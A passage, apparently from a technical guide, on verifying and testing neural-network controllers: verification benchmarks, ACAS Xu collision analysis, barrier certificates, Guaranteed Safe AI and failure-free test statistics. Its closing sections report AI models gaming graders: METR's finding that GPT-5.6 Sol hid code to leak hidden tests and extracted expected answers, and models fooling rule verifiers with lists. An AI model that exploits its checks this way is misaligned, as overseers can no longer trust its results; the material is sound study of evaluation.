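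Proofs can take much longer for larger regions. Katz and colleagues also tested whether the advisory at single input points stayed the same when every input changed by up to a given amount. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about 4 hours for changes of up to 0.1. They warned that rounding errors in their solver's floating-point arithmetic could in principle make a result wrong.

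### What the tools could do in 2026

The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, runs all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its regular track. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 questions in all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It combines bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound.

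| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per question | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 15 minutes on average | 100% |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 minutes on average | 99% |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |
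| Image classifier, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 61.5%, or 100% if a doubtful claim is right |

Three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including some that never finished in 2017, and answered many of them in 1 to 5 seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the gain, and tool developers have had years to tune their settings on these particular networks. Even so, tools can now easily check a controller with a few physical inputs and hundreds of neurons.

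The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its questions only one pixel can change, which probably leaves few neurons undecided. The lower scores are also partly due to the choice of questions, because the proposers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed the images that a basic method could already verify.

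For networks that take images, the properties are also weaker. Nobody can formally specify the set of all runway pictures, so the property in most image benchmarks is that the answer stays the same when the pixels of one particular picture change slightly. A proof then covers only small changes to that picture. The taxiing benchmark avoids this by adding a second network that generates the controller's camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, but the proof covers only images that the second network can generate.

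An assessor also has to consider whether a tool's "holds" answers can be trusted. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The organisers detect a false "holds" mainly when another tool produces a counterexample, so a mistake shared by all the tools would go unnoticed. The last row of the table therefore has two figures. ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, while the next best tool proved 123. Nearly all the questions with known counterexamples had been removed from that benchmark, so a tool that always answered "holds" might not lose any points. Other tools are not claimed to be sound. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound".

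The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The verifier itself is an ordinary program, and having been written with AI help would not rule it out as a TQL-5 tool. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for each tool to output a proof with every "holds" result, so that a small program could check the proof, as with proof-carrying code.

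### Training a network that tools can verify

Developers can make verification easier before training starts. For a controller that docks one spacecraft with another, Mandal and colleagues reduced the two hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20 each and replaced tanh with ReLU, which most verification tools support. They also stopped giving the network the spacecraft's speed and speed limit as separate inputs, so that it would be less likely to learn irregular paths. They replaced the circular docking zone, which linear constraints cannot describe exactly, with a square that fits inside it. A spacecraft that reaches the square has also reached the circle, so a proof for the square also covers the circle. However, they cut the starting distance from 150 m to 5 m, so an assessor would have to treat the result as covering a much smaller operational domain.

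Training can also make a network easier to verify. One approach calculates interval limits on the network's output for a region around each training example and penalises the network when those limits leave the allowed set. For the tank, it would keep adjusting the weights because the calculated upper limit of 0.1 is outside the allowed set, although the true output never exceeds −0.2. This produces a network whose limits are tight enough for a quick proof.

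Making a network wider can undo some of this. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to be verifiable. A standard network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and a tool proved that 66.0% were both correct and stable under small pixel changes. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the proved share fell to 60.3%. The tool timed out after 1,000 seconds on 14.3% of images, up from 6.6% with the standard network.

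Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in difficulty. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but neurons that were settled become undecided. In the tank network, for example, x − 7 equals

1.7 + ReLU(x − 8.7) − ReLU(8.7 − x)

The original neuron was active from 8.4 to 9 m, but each of these two neurons is active in only half of that range. A generator could produce structures like this by accident, so a slow proof doesn't mean that the policy is complicated.

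Developers may train a network specifically to pass the verifier. This cannot produce a false pass if the verifier is sound, but if it has a bug, repeated training gives the generator many chances to produce a network that passes because of the bug. Training for one property may also damage behaviour that no property covers. The easiest tank network to verify is one that always outputs y = −1, so the team also has to check the earlier requirement that the valve opens below 4 m. The original network meets this requirement because y is exactly 1 at those levels.

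### What a timeout means

If a tool runs out of time, it has shown neither that the property holds nor that it fails. A violation may exist even if the tool has not found one by then. One competition benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately hidden violations. The competition winner found counterexamples for 45 of the benchmark's 60 questions, while PyRAT, which came third overall, found 7 and CORA found none.

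The share of solved questions is also not a probability of safety. Timeouts tend to occur where the output comes close to its limit, because the bounds then have to be very tight. In the tank network, interval arithmetic overestimates y by half the width of each part. The true maximum is −0.2, so two parts were enough. If it were −0.001, the proof would need about 300 equal parts. For a network with five inputs, cutting each into 300 would produce 2.4 trillion parts. Good tools cut only where necessary, but the inputs that remain unproved are often those where the output is closest to its limit.

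An assessor should therefore count a timeout as a missing proof. The team can allow more time, try another sound tool, or divide the region and record which parts it has proved. If some parts remain unproved, the team can exclude them from the operational domain if a reliable mechanism keeps the system out of them or takes over from the network there. The team can also retrain the network, but then it has to repeat every proof, even those that succeeded.

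## Proving that the controller and the plant together stay safe

A proof about a network's output covers a single decision, but a controller makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. A controller could satisfy this property and still fail to avoid a collision. Suppose it commands a strong left turn for one second, then alternates between strong right and strong left turns of two seconds each. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, so the aircraft never points more than 3 degrees away from its original course. The controller satisfies the property because it always commands a turn, but the aircraft keeps flying towards the intruder.

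To rule this out, an assessor has to analyse the *closed loop*, meaning the policy and the plant acting on each other over time.

### Collisions in an early ACAS Xu prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop for the same 45 networks. Their assumptions favour the system: the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. Real encounters are harder, so a collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the design. Each encounter starts just outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles). They count it as unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

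The method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network sees them. The coarsest grid had a spacing of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states in a grid cell get the same advisory, which the tool finds by running the network. This works for networks of any size or type because it doesn't require reasoning about their neurons, but the network must have few inputs.

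The method then searches backwards from the collisions. It takes a small set of collision states and computes exactly which states lead there in one second under a given advisory. It discards the states where the network would have given a different advisory, and repeats the step with the rest. If no states remain, none of those collisions can happen. If the search gets back to a state outside the system's range, it has found an ordinary encounter that ends in a collision. The coarse grid gave 1,267,200 sets of collision states to check.

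A collision found this way occurs in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran ran the original networks from the same starting point. If no collision occurred, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process ends either with a safety proof for a rounded system or with a collision in the original one.

The first collisions usually appeared in less than a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks. In one collision, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but their own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turn it back into danger. Developers often judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions in simulation with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause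 collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles point in the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite extremes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

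Random simulation found far fewer kinds of failure than the backward search. On average, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when the altitude difference was changing. Bak and Tran ran 150 million encounters of each type, and the system's own aircraft flew no faster than 453 feet per second in any of the collisions, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

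The search also produced a proof that the rounded system has no collisions in a smaller operational domain, where its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, so a team using it would also have to install the rounding step. Bak and Tran suggest this could suit certification, since the rounded system behaves like a large lookup table. The analysis checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets to cover the motion between checks.

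### Reachability analysis

Most closed-loop tools work forwards. *Reachability analysis* starts with the set of all permitted initial states and computes which states the loop can reach after one step, two steps and so on:

R₀ = all initial states

Rₖ₊₁ = all states f(x, N(x)) with x in Rₖ

In state x, the network issues the command N(x), and the plant's state one step later is f(x, N(x)). Applying this update k times to the set of possible initial states gives the set of states the system can reach after each step. If none of these sets, including the initial one, contains an unsafe state, the closed loop is safe for k steps.

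The exact sets soon become complicated, because a ReLU network treats parts of a set differently and can cut it into more pieces at every step. Most tools therefore replace each set with a simpler one that contains it, such as a box. This *over-approximation* is sound because if the larger set avoids unsafe states, the exact one does too. But the next step starts from the larger set, so the excess can grow.

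Suppose the tank has a valve that can adjust the flow continuously, and e is the level minus its target. Each second, the controller changes the level by u = −0.5e, so the new difference is e + u, or half the old one. A simple tool stores one range for e and another for u, and adds them. If e is between −1 and 1 m, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5 m, and the tool computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 m for the sum, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5 m.

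| Time | True range of e | Range calculated by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 s | ±0.5 m | ±1.5 m |
| 2 s | ±0.25 m | ±2.25 m |
| 5 s | ±0.03 m | ±7.6 m |
| 10 s | ±0.001 m | ±58 m |

The controller works very well, but the tool no longer tracks the connection between a high level and the command to lower it. Better tools, such as those that use bound propagation, keep this connection as a linear formula, which solves the problem here. With a real network, the formula is usually only approximate, so each step still adds some overestimation.

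The shape used to enclose the possible states also affects how much the analysis overestimates them. When an aircraft turns, its set of possible states rotates, and an upright box around a square rotated by 45 degrees has to be 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the analysis rotates each box and draws a new upright box around it, then after eight rotations the real set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide.

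Splitting the initial set into small pieces reduces the excess but takes more computation. Bak and Tran describe a forward analysis of a simpler collision avoidance system, with both aircraft at fixed speeds, that needed 74 million pieces and 227 hours of processor time. Their own search took about a minute at those speeds, but it proved safety only for a rounded system.

If an over-approximated set touches the danger zone, the overlap may contain only states the system can't reach, so the result is as inconclusive as a timeout. The analysis also covers only a limited number of steps, unless some later set lies entirely inside the earlier ones. A limited number of steps may be enough for a landing, which is over in minutes, but not for a tank controller that runs for years.

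### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A *safety certificate* is a mathematical function or proof, checkable on its own, that shows a closed loop stays safe. The most common kind is a *barrier certificate*, a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every state x′ that can follow x.

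The closed loop starts with B at zero or below, and no step can make B positive, so the loop never reaches an unsafe state. This holds for any number of steps, although the checker only has to examine one.

A barrier shows that something bad never happens, which is called a *safety* property. It does not show that an aircraft ever reaches its target altitude. This is a *liveness* property, which means that something good eventually happens, and engineers prove it with a *Lyapunov function* V. For a target state x\*, the conditions are:

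1. V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state x.
2. V(x′) < V(x) whenever x is not the target and x′ is the next state.

V decreases like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If V and the closed loop are continuous and the state stays within a bounded region, the state approaches the target. In the example with the adjustable valve, V can be the size of e, which halves every second. Showing this takes one line of algebra and answers the question that was still open after ten steps with boxes.

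To show that the system reaches a target region, engineers can require that a function V of the state is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount ε at each step outside the region. The system then reaches the region within V(x₀)/ε steps, where x₀ is the starting state.

### A certificate for the tank

The original tank has a valve that takes 2 seconds to close, a controller that samples every second, and an inflow of 0.2 m/s. The requirement that the level never exceeds 9 m cannot serve as its own barrier. A level of 8.9 m with the valve open meets the requirement, but the level will be 9.1 m a second later. A certificate therefore has to exclude states that are still safe but from which the controller can no longer prevent an overflow. These conditions, which apply at each sample, do so:

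| Valve | Condition |
|---|---|
| Open | level ≤ 8.6 |
| Closing | level + 0.2 × seconds left ≤ 9 |
| Closed | level ≤ 9 |

For each valve position, B is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side. When control starts, the level is at most 8 m, so all three conditions hold even if the valve is just beginning to close. If the level is above 9 m, they all fail. That leaves the third requirement of a barrier, that every step preserves the conditions:

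| At a sample | The controller | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| Open, below 8.4 m | may leave the valve open | The level is below 8.4 + 0.2 = 8.6 m |
| Open, 8.4 to 8.6 m | orders it to close, so the sum is at most 8.6 + 0.4 = 9 | The sum is still at most 9 |
| Closing, 8.4 m or more | lets it close | The level has risen by 0.2 and 0.2 × seconds left has fallen by 0.2, so the sum is unchanged |
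| Closed, 8.4 m or more | keeps it closed | The level has fallen |
| Closing or closed, below 8.4 m | may open it | The level is below 8.6 m |

When the valve finishes closing, no closing time remains, so the sum equals the level, which is at most 9 m. The level moves in only one direction between samples, so it cannot exceed 9 m between samples either. The proof covers every possible level and any length of time, without a grid.

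The closed-loop proof relies on only one fact about the controller, that it orders the valve to close at every reading from 8.4 to 9 m. The previous section's proof about single outputs established this fact for the small tank network, and the certificate supplies the other premises.

Now suppose the inflow is really 0.25 m/s:

| Time | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | just under 8.40 m | The controller leaves the valve open |
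| 1 s | just under 8.65 m | The controller orders the valve to close |
| 3 s | just under 9.15 m | The valve is closed, 15 cm too late |

The proof contains no mistake, but it applies to a tank that fills more slowly. A checker that uses the correct inflow would reject the certificate at its first step, since 8.4 + 0.25 is more than 8.6, but one that uses the old inflow would accept it. An inflow of r metres per second requires a threshold of at most 9 − 3r, which is 8.25 m here. The team can also treat r as an upper limit, so that the original proof covers every inflow up to 0.2 m/s, including one that varies.

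### Training a network to be the certificate

An engineer can find the tank's certificate by hand, but this is rarely possible for a network that controls a vehicle. Researchers instead train a second network to act as the certificate. They train it until the conditions hold at many sampled states, and then a verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates one of them. They add any such state to the training data and repeat the cycle until the verifier proves that none remain.

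A wrong certificate fails this check, so it cannot make an unsafe controller pass. The same is true of a wrong invariant in proof-carrying code. An untrusted generator can therefore supply both the controller and the certificate. This check is harder than checking the controller alone, because the verifier has to follow each state through the controller, the plant and the certificate in turn.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) applied certificates to the spacecraft docking problem. A 12 kg spacecraft uses thrusters to approach another in two dimensions, and its speed limit depends on the distance between them. The state has two position and two velocity variables. Earlier methods had been unable to verify that the spacecraft both arrives and keeps to the speed limit.

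Mandal and colleagues later compared k-induction, certificates and reachability analysis on this problem. A *k-induction* proof shows that a statement holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next. They proved liveness using k-induction together with training designed to make verification easier, and proved both liveness and safety using certificates. Reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee. They left more complex and realistic systems to future work.

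Verifiers tend to struggle as the number of state variables grows, and four is not many. An aircraft that moves and rotates freely in three dimensions has twelve, before counting those for its engines or sensors. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's thesis from May 2026, Ammann calls learned certificates a promising alternative where a conventional proof may be intractable. One of the examples is a network that keeps a power grid stable.

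### Demanding proofs from powerful AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes requiring guarantees of this kind from powerful AI systems in general. The approach needs a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*. For a control policy, these are the plant model, the required property and the checker. The verifier may produce a full proof or only a limit on the probability of harm. The AI system can be made in any way, and need not be interpretable, as long as the verifier can show that the system or its output meets the specification.

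Some researchers argue that testing cannot assure that the controller and the plant together stay safe, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would give:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data |
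| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with machine learning, that human experts fully audit |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A limit on the pitch command is an example of level 5 because it concerns only the program's output. At levels 1 and 2, an assessor has to check whether the same AI system produced both the world model and the policy, because the model might then share the policy's mistakes.

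Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In an hour of flight with one step per second, n is 3,600. Meeting the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure this way would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which is as impractical to confirm by testing as the limit itself. Doubt about the model therefore remains even after the policy is proved safe in it.

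The UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on such tools since mid-2024, with a budget of £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan was to show AI systems doing useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a *gatekeeper* that verifies what it does.

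In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised models to use the tools. Dalrymple, then the director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear in general models anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for this work to the tools. It later cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, still aims to control physical systems, but only once the tools have matured.

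ARIA gives the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence as its reasons, and does not cite any failure to prove things about physical systems. Still, applying the proposal to cybersecurity tests it where the world model is least in doubt, because engineers can define exactly what each instruction in a program does, while they can only measure something physical, such as how fast a tank fills.

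### Whether an adequate world model can exist

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

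Dickson thinks the problem is much worse for the most serious AI threats. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. It would also require detailed data on the body's initial state, which nobody has. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calling such models "wildly past the state of the art". A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the actual proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

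*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be inexact as long as it is sound. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature or needing complete initial data. Treating the tank's inflow as "at most 0.2 m/s" works the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues would also model people this way, by listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

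Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a model good enough for an attacker to find one working plan may still miss some of the ways things could go wrong, and a verifier needs a model that covers them all. They argue more convincingly that any method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that in a formal model these are at least written down where an assessor can examine them.

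The remaining dispute is whether a sound model can be narrow enough to be useful. A commenter on the reply called this claim "risible" and added that monitoring the system in operation would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can check the model. If the tank is only half full and its level rises by 25 cm in a second, the assumed inflow is wrong, and there is still plenty of time to close the valve.

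The point about narrowness is harder to answer. If the engineers are so unsure of the inflow that they allow for anything up to 1.67 m/s, the safe threshold, 9 − 3r, drops to about 4 m. The valve is supposed to open below that level, so the tank can hardly fill. At 3 m/s the threshold is zero, and the only policy they can prove safe is one that never opens the valve. Collision avoidance has the same difficulty. Bak and Tran note that no system can guarantee separation from an intruder that is faster and manoeuvres to cause a collision. Any safety proof has to assume there are no such intruders, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from observing how real aircraft fly.

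## Testing a policy whose generator may have learned the tests

Engineers can test a policy that is too complex to verify, and if they test it on the real machine, the result doesn't depend on a plant model. But tests cover only the runs the engineers made, so any conclusion about other runs is statistical. Such a conclusion is justified only if nobody chose or trained the policy to pass those particular tests, and with a learned planner this can easily be false.

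### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a policy fails on a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent. It then passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the policy's failure rate is 1%, because a policy that fails more often than that has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300.

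This works well for safety functions that wait for a demand:

| Level | Must fail on fewer than | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

The pressure-vessel valve requires a risk reduction factor of 150, so it needs about 450 tests, which take one working day at a minute each. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends such testing at SIL 4 but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

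For a function in continuous operation, testing is measured in hours instead of runs. Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion 10-hour missions. If one copy is tested, the expected wait for the first failure is over a million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and they note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than 10.

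Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer with no prior opinion who has seen t₀ hours without a failure should expect the next t hours to be free of failures with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). A billion hours without a failure therefore gives only even odds of another billion. An observer who wants more confidence from less testing needs strong prior beliefs, and those need evidence too.

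Running tests faster than real time helps mainly with systems that rarely receive inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could reach their target in 16 days. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so it would still need over a million years. Many simulators running in parallel can produce billions of simulated hours, as they did for ACAS X, but the result depends on how closely the simulator matches real flight.

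Engineers normally fix the failures they find, but extrapolating from the improvement may still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except a long run without failures after the fix. Fixing a neural network usually means retraining it, which can change every weight, so the count of failure-free hours has to restart at zero.

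A generator's good record adds little evidence that its next policy is good. If a development method has succeeded in all n past uses, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a planner that has produced 20 good policies and no bad ones, this is 21/22, so the next policy has a 1 in 22 chance of being bad. Even this estimate assumes that the new task resembles the old ones and that someone could tell the first 20 policies were good.

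Runs also have to be independent. Durand and colleagues set aside 3,488 real images to test their runway detector, but these come from only nine flights, and consecutive images of the same runway look much alike. If each flight counted as one test, nine successes would only show that the failure rate is below 28%.

### Searching for failures

Random tests mostly repeat ordinary situations. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for failures deliberately, using reinforcement learning to find likely paths to failure in a simulator. A second learned policy, the tester, controls everything that the simulator would otherwise draw at random, such as gusts, sensor errors and pilot delays. Among the runs that end in failure, it tries to find the one with the highest value of

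log p(d₁) + log p(d₂) + … + log p(dₙ)

Here dₖ is the disturbance at step k and p(dₖ) is its probability in the simulator. During training, the tester gets a higher reward for coming closer to a failure and a lower one for using improbable disturbances.

Suppose the tank's valve closes at the cautious threshold of 8 m, but each sensor reading has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going missing. When a reading is missing, the controller repeats its last command. Each reading missed when the valve should close adds 0.2 m to the final level. Two in a row still leave the water within 9 m, but three in a row make the tank overflow. The chance of this is about one in a billion per fill, so random simulation would probably miss it. A tester that gets more reward as the water rises can find it quickly.

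The engineers learn how the policy can fail, but not how often it will. If the tester causes 50 overflows in 10,000 runs, that doesn't mean the failure rate is 0.5%, because the tester picked the disturbances. The one-in-a-billion probability is for a single path, and there may be many others. That figure is also correct only if missing readings are independent. If a loose cable causes them, they come in bursts, and an overflow could be hundreds of thousands of times more likely. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a bound like 3/n either, because nobody knows how many of the possible failures it would have found.

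Durand and colleagues use a related method that does estimate the failure probability. They test the policy at carefully chosen points in the operational domain, fit a simple model of where it fails, and weight the failing region by how often those conditions occur. In a demonstration that they stopped early, they estimated the runway detector's failure probability at 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, above the limit of 10⁻⁴. One remedy they suggested was to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. The estimate's accuracy depends on the fitted model, which can miss a small failing region between test points.

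### Selection against the tests

The bound of 3/n holds for a policy that was fixed before anyone ran the tests. A policy that fails 1% of its runs passes 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Now suppose a generator produces 100 such policies, and the team tests them all and submits one that passed. If their passes are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

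This procedure almost always produces a winner with 300 clean runs, even when every candidate fails 1% of its runs. An assessor who sees only the winner and those runs would calculate, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1%. A clean winner is less likely if the candidates are near copies that fail on the same inputs, because they then tend to pass or fail the same tests.

Training has a stronger effect than choosing the highest-scoring policy, because it changes the policy in whatever direction improves the score. Suppose the tank's test suite starts every fill with the valve open and the level at a whole number of metres. The water rises by 20 cm between readings, so the controller always reads 8.0, 8.2, 8.4 and 8.6 m. A program with the faulty threshold of 8.5 m signals the valve to close at 8.6 m, the level stops at exactly 9 m, and every test passes.

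A generator rewarded for a full tank will favor this over the correct threshold of 8.4 m, which stops the water at 8.8 m in these tests. Every threshold above 8.4 m and up to 8.6 m gives identical results, so the tests don't steer the generator away from 8.6 m. In service, where readings can fall anywhere, a threshold of 8.6 m makes nearly every fill overflow. The policy is fitted to a regularity in the tests that the real tank doesn't share, even though it contains nothing that detects a test.

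### Volkswagen's emissions software

A program can also detect when it is being tested and change its behaviour. The best-documented industrial case is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the time since the engine started and the air pressure to detect this test, during which it kept nitrogen oxides within the limit. On the road it switched to other settings that raised them to between 10 and 40 times the limit.

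The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The results, published in 2014, showed that two Volkswagen models greatly exceeded the emissions limit on the road, although both had met it on the rollers. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted what the software did only after the regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesel models for the next year without an explanation.

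US regulations define a *defeat device* as a design element that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and makes the emission controls less effective in normal driving. Exceptions include cases where the official test substantially includes those conditions, or where the change protects the engine from damage. Manufacturers have to disclose all such elements when they apply for certification, and Volkswagen hadn't disclosed this one.

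This definition compares what the car does in tests with what it does in normal use, so it doesn't require finding out what anyone intended. That makes it a good model for learned policies. At Volkswagen, people wrote the switch, and an investigator could find it in the code. A neural network could come to depend on a similar cue, such as sensor readings without noise, because the cue happened to predict reward in training. Nobody would have asked for this, and there would be no line of code to find. (Somebody could also train such a switch in deliberately.)

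### AI models that exploit their graders

Plenty of evidence now shows that trained models exploit the way people score them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It considers a model to be cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

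The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs:

| Detected cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same way, though it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect this rate. Under the usual rule, any cheating that METR missed would still count as success. METR also warns that if future models show much less of this behaviour, they may only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says this did not change its conclusions.

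This evaluation was about software tasks, but a language model that writes a control policy may be able to read the assessor's files. If it works in the same environment as the tests, it can write a policy that contains the expected answers. The frozen policy cannot read the files itself, but it will keep passing those tests.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a simpler shortcut. The models had to infer a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but models trained with automatic checks often listed each train's direction instead. The checker accepted these lists because it only compared answers for the given trains. The researchers then tested each answer on logically equivalent versions of the task, where a real rule still works but a list does not. In controlled experiments, training with the original check produced the shortcut, and training with the stricter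 check eliminated it.

### Training on an imperfect check

In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, a program checks each of the model's answers and returns the reward. Usually nobody can measure exactly how far the check departs from what the developers want. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where this is possible. A small language model has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, by naming the features of the situation that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the researchers could compute the correct reasons exactly.

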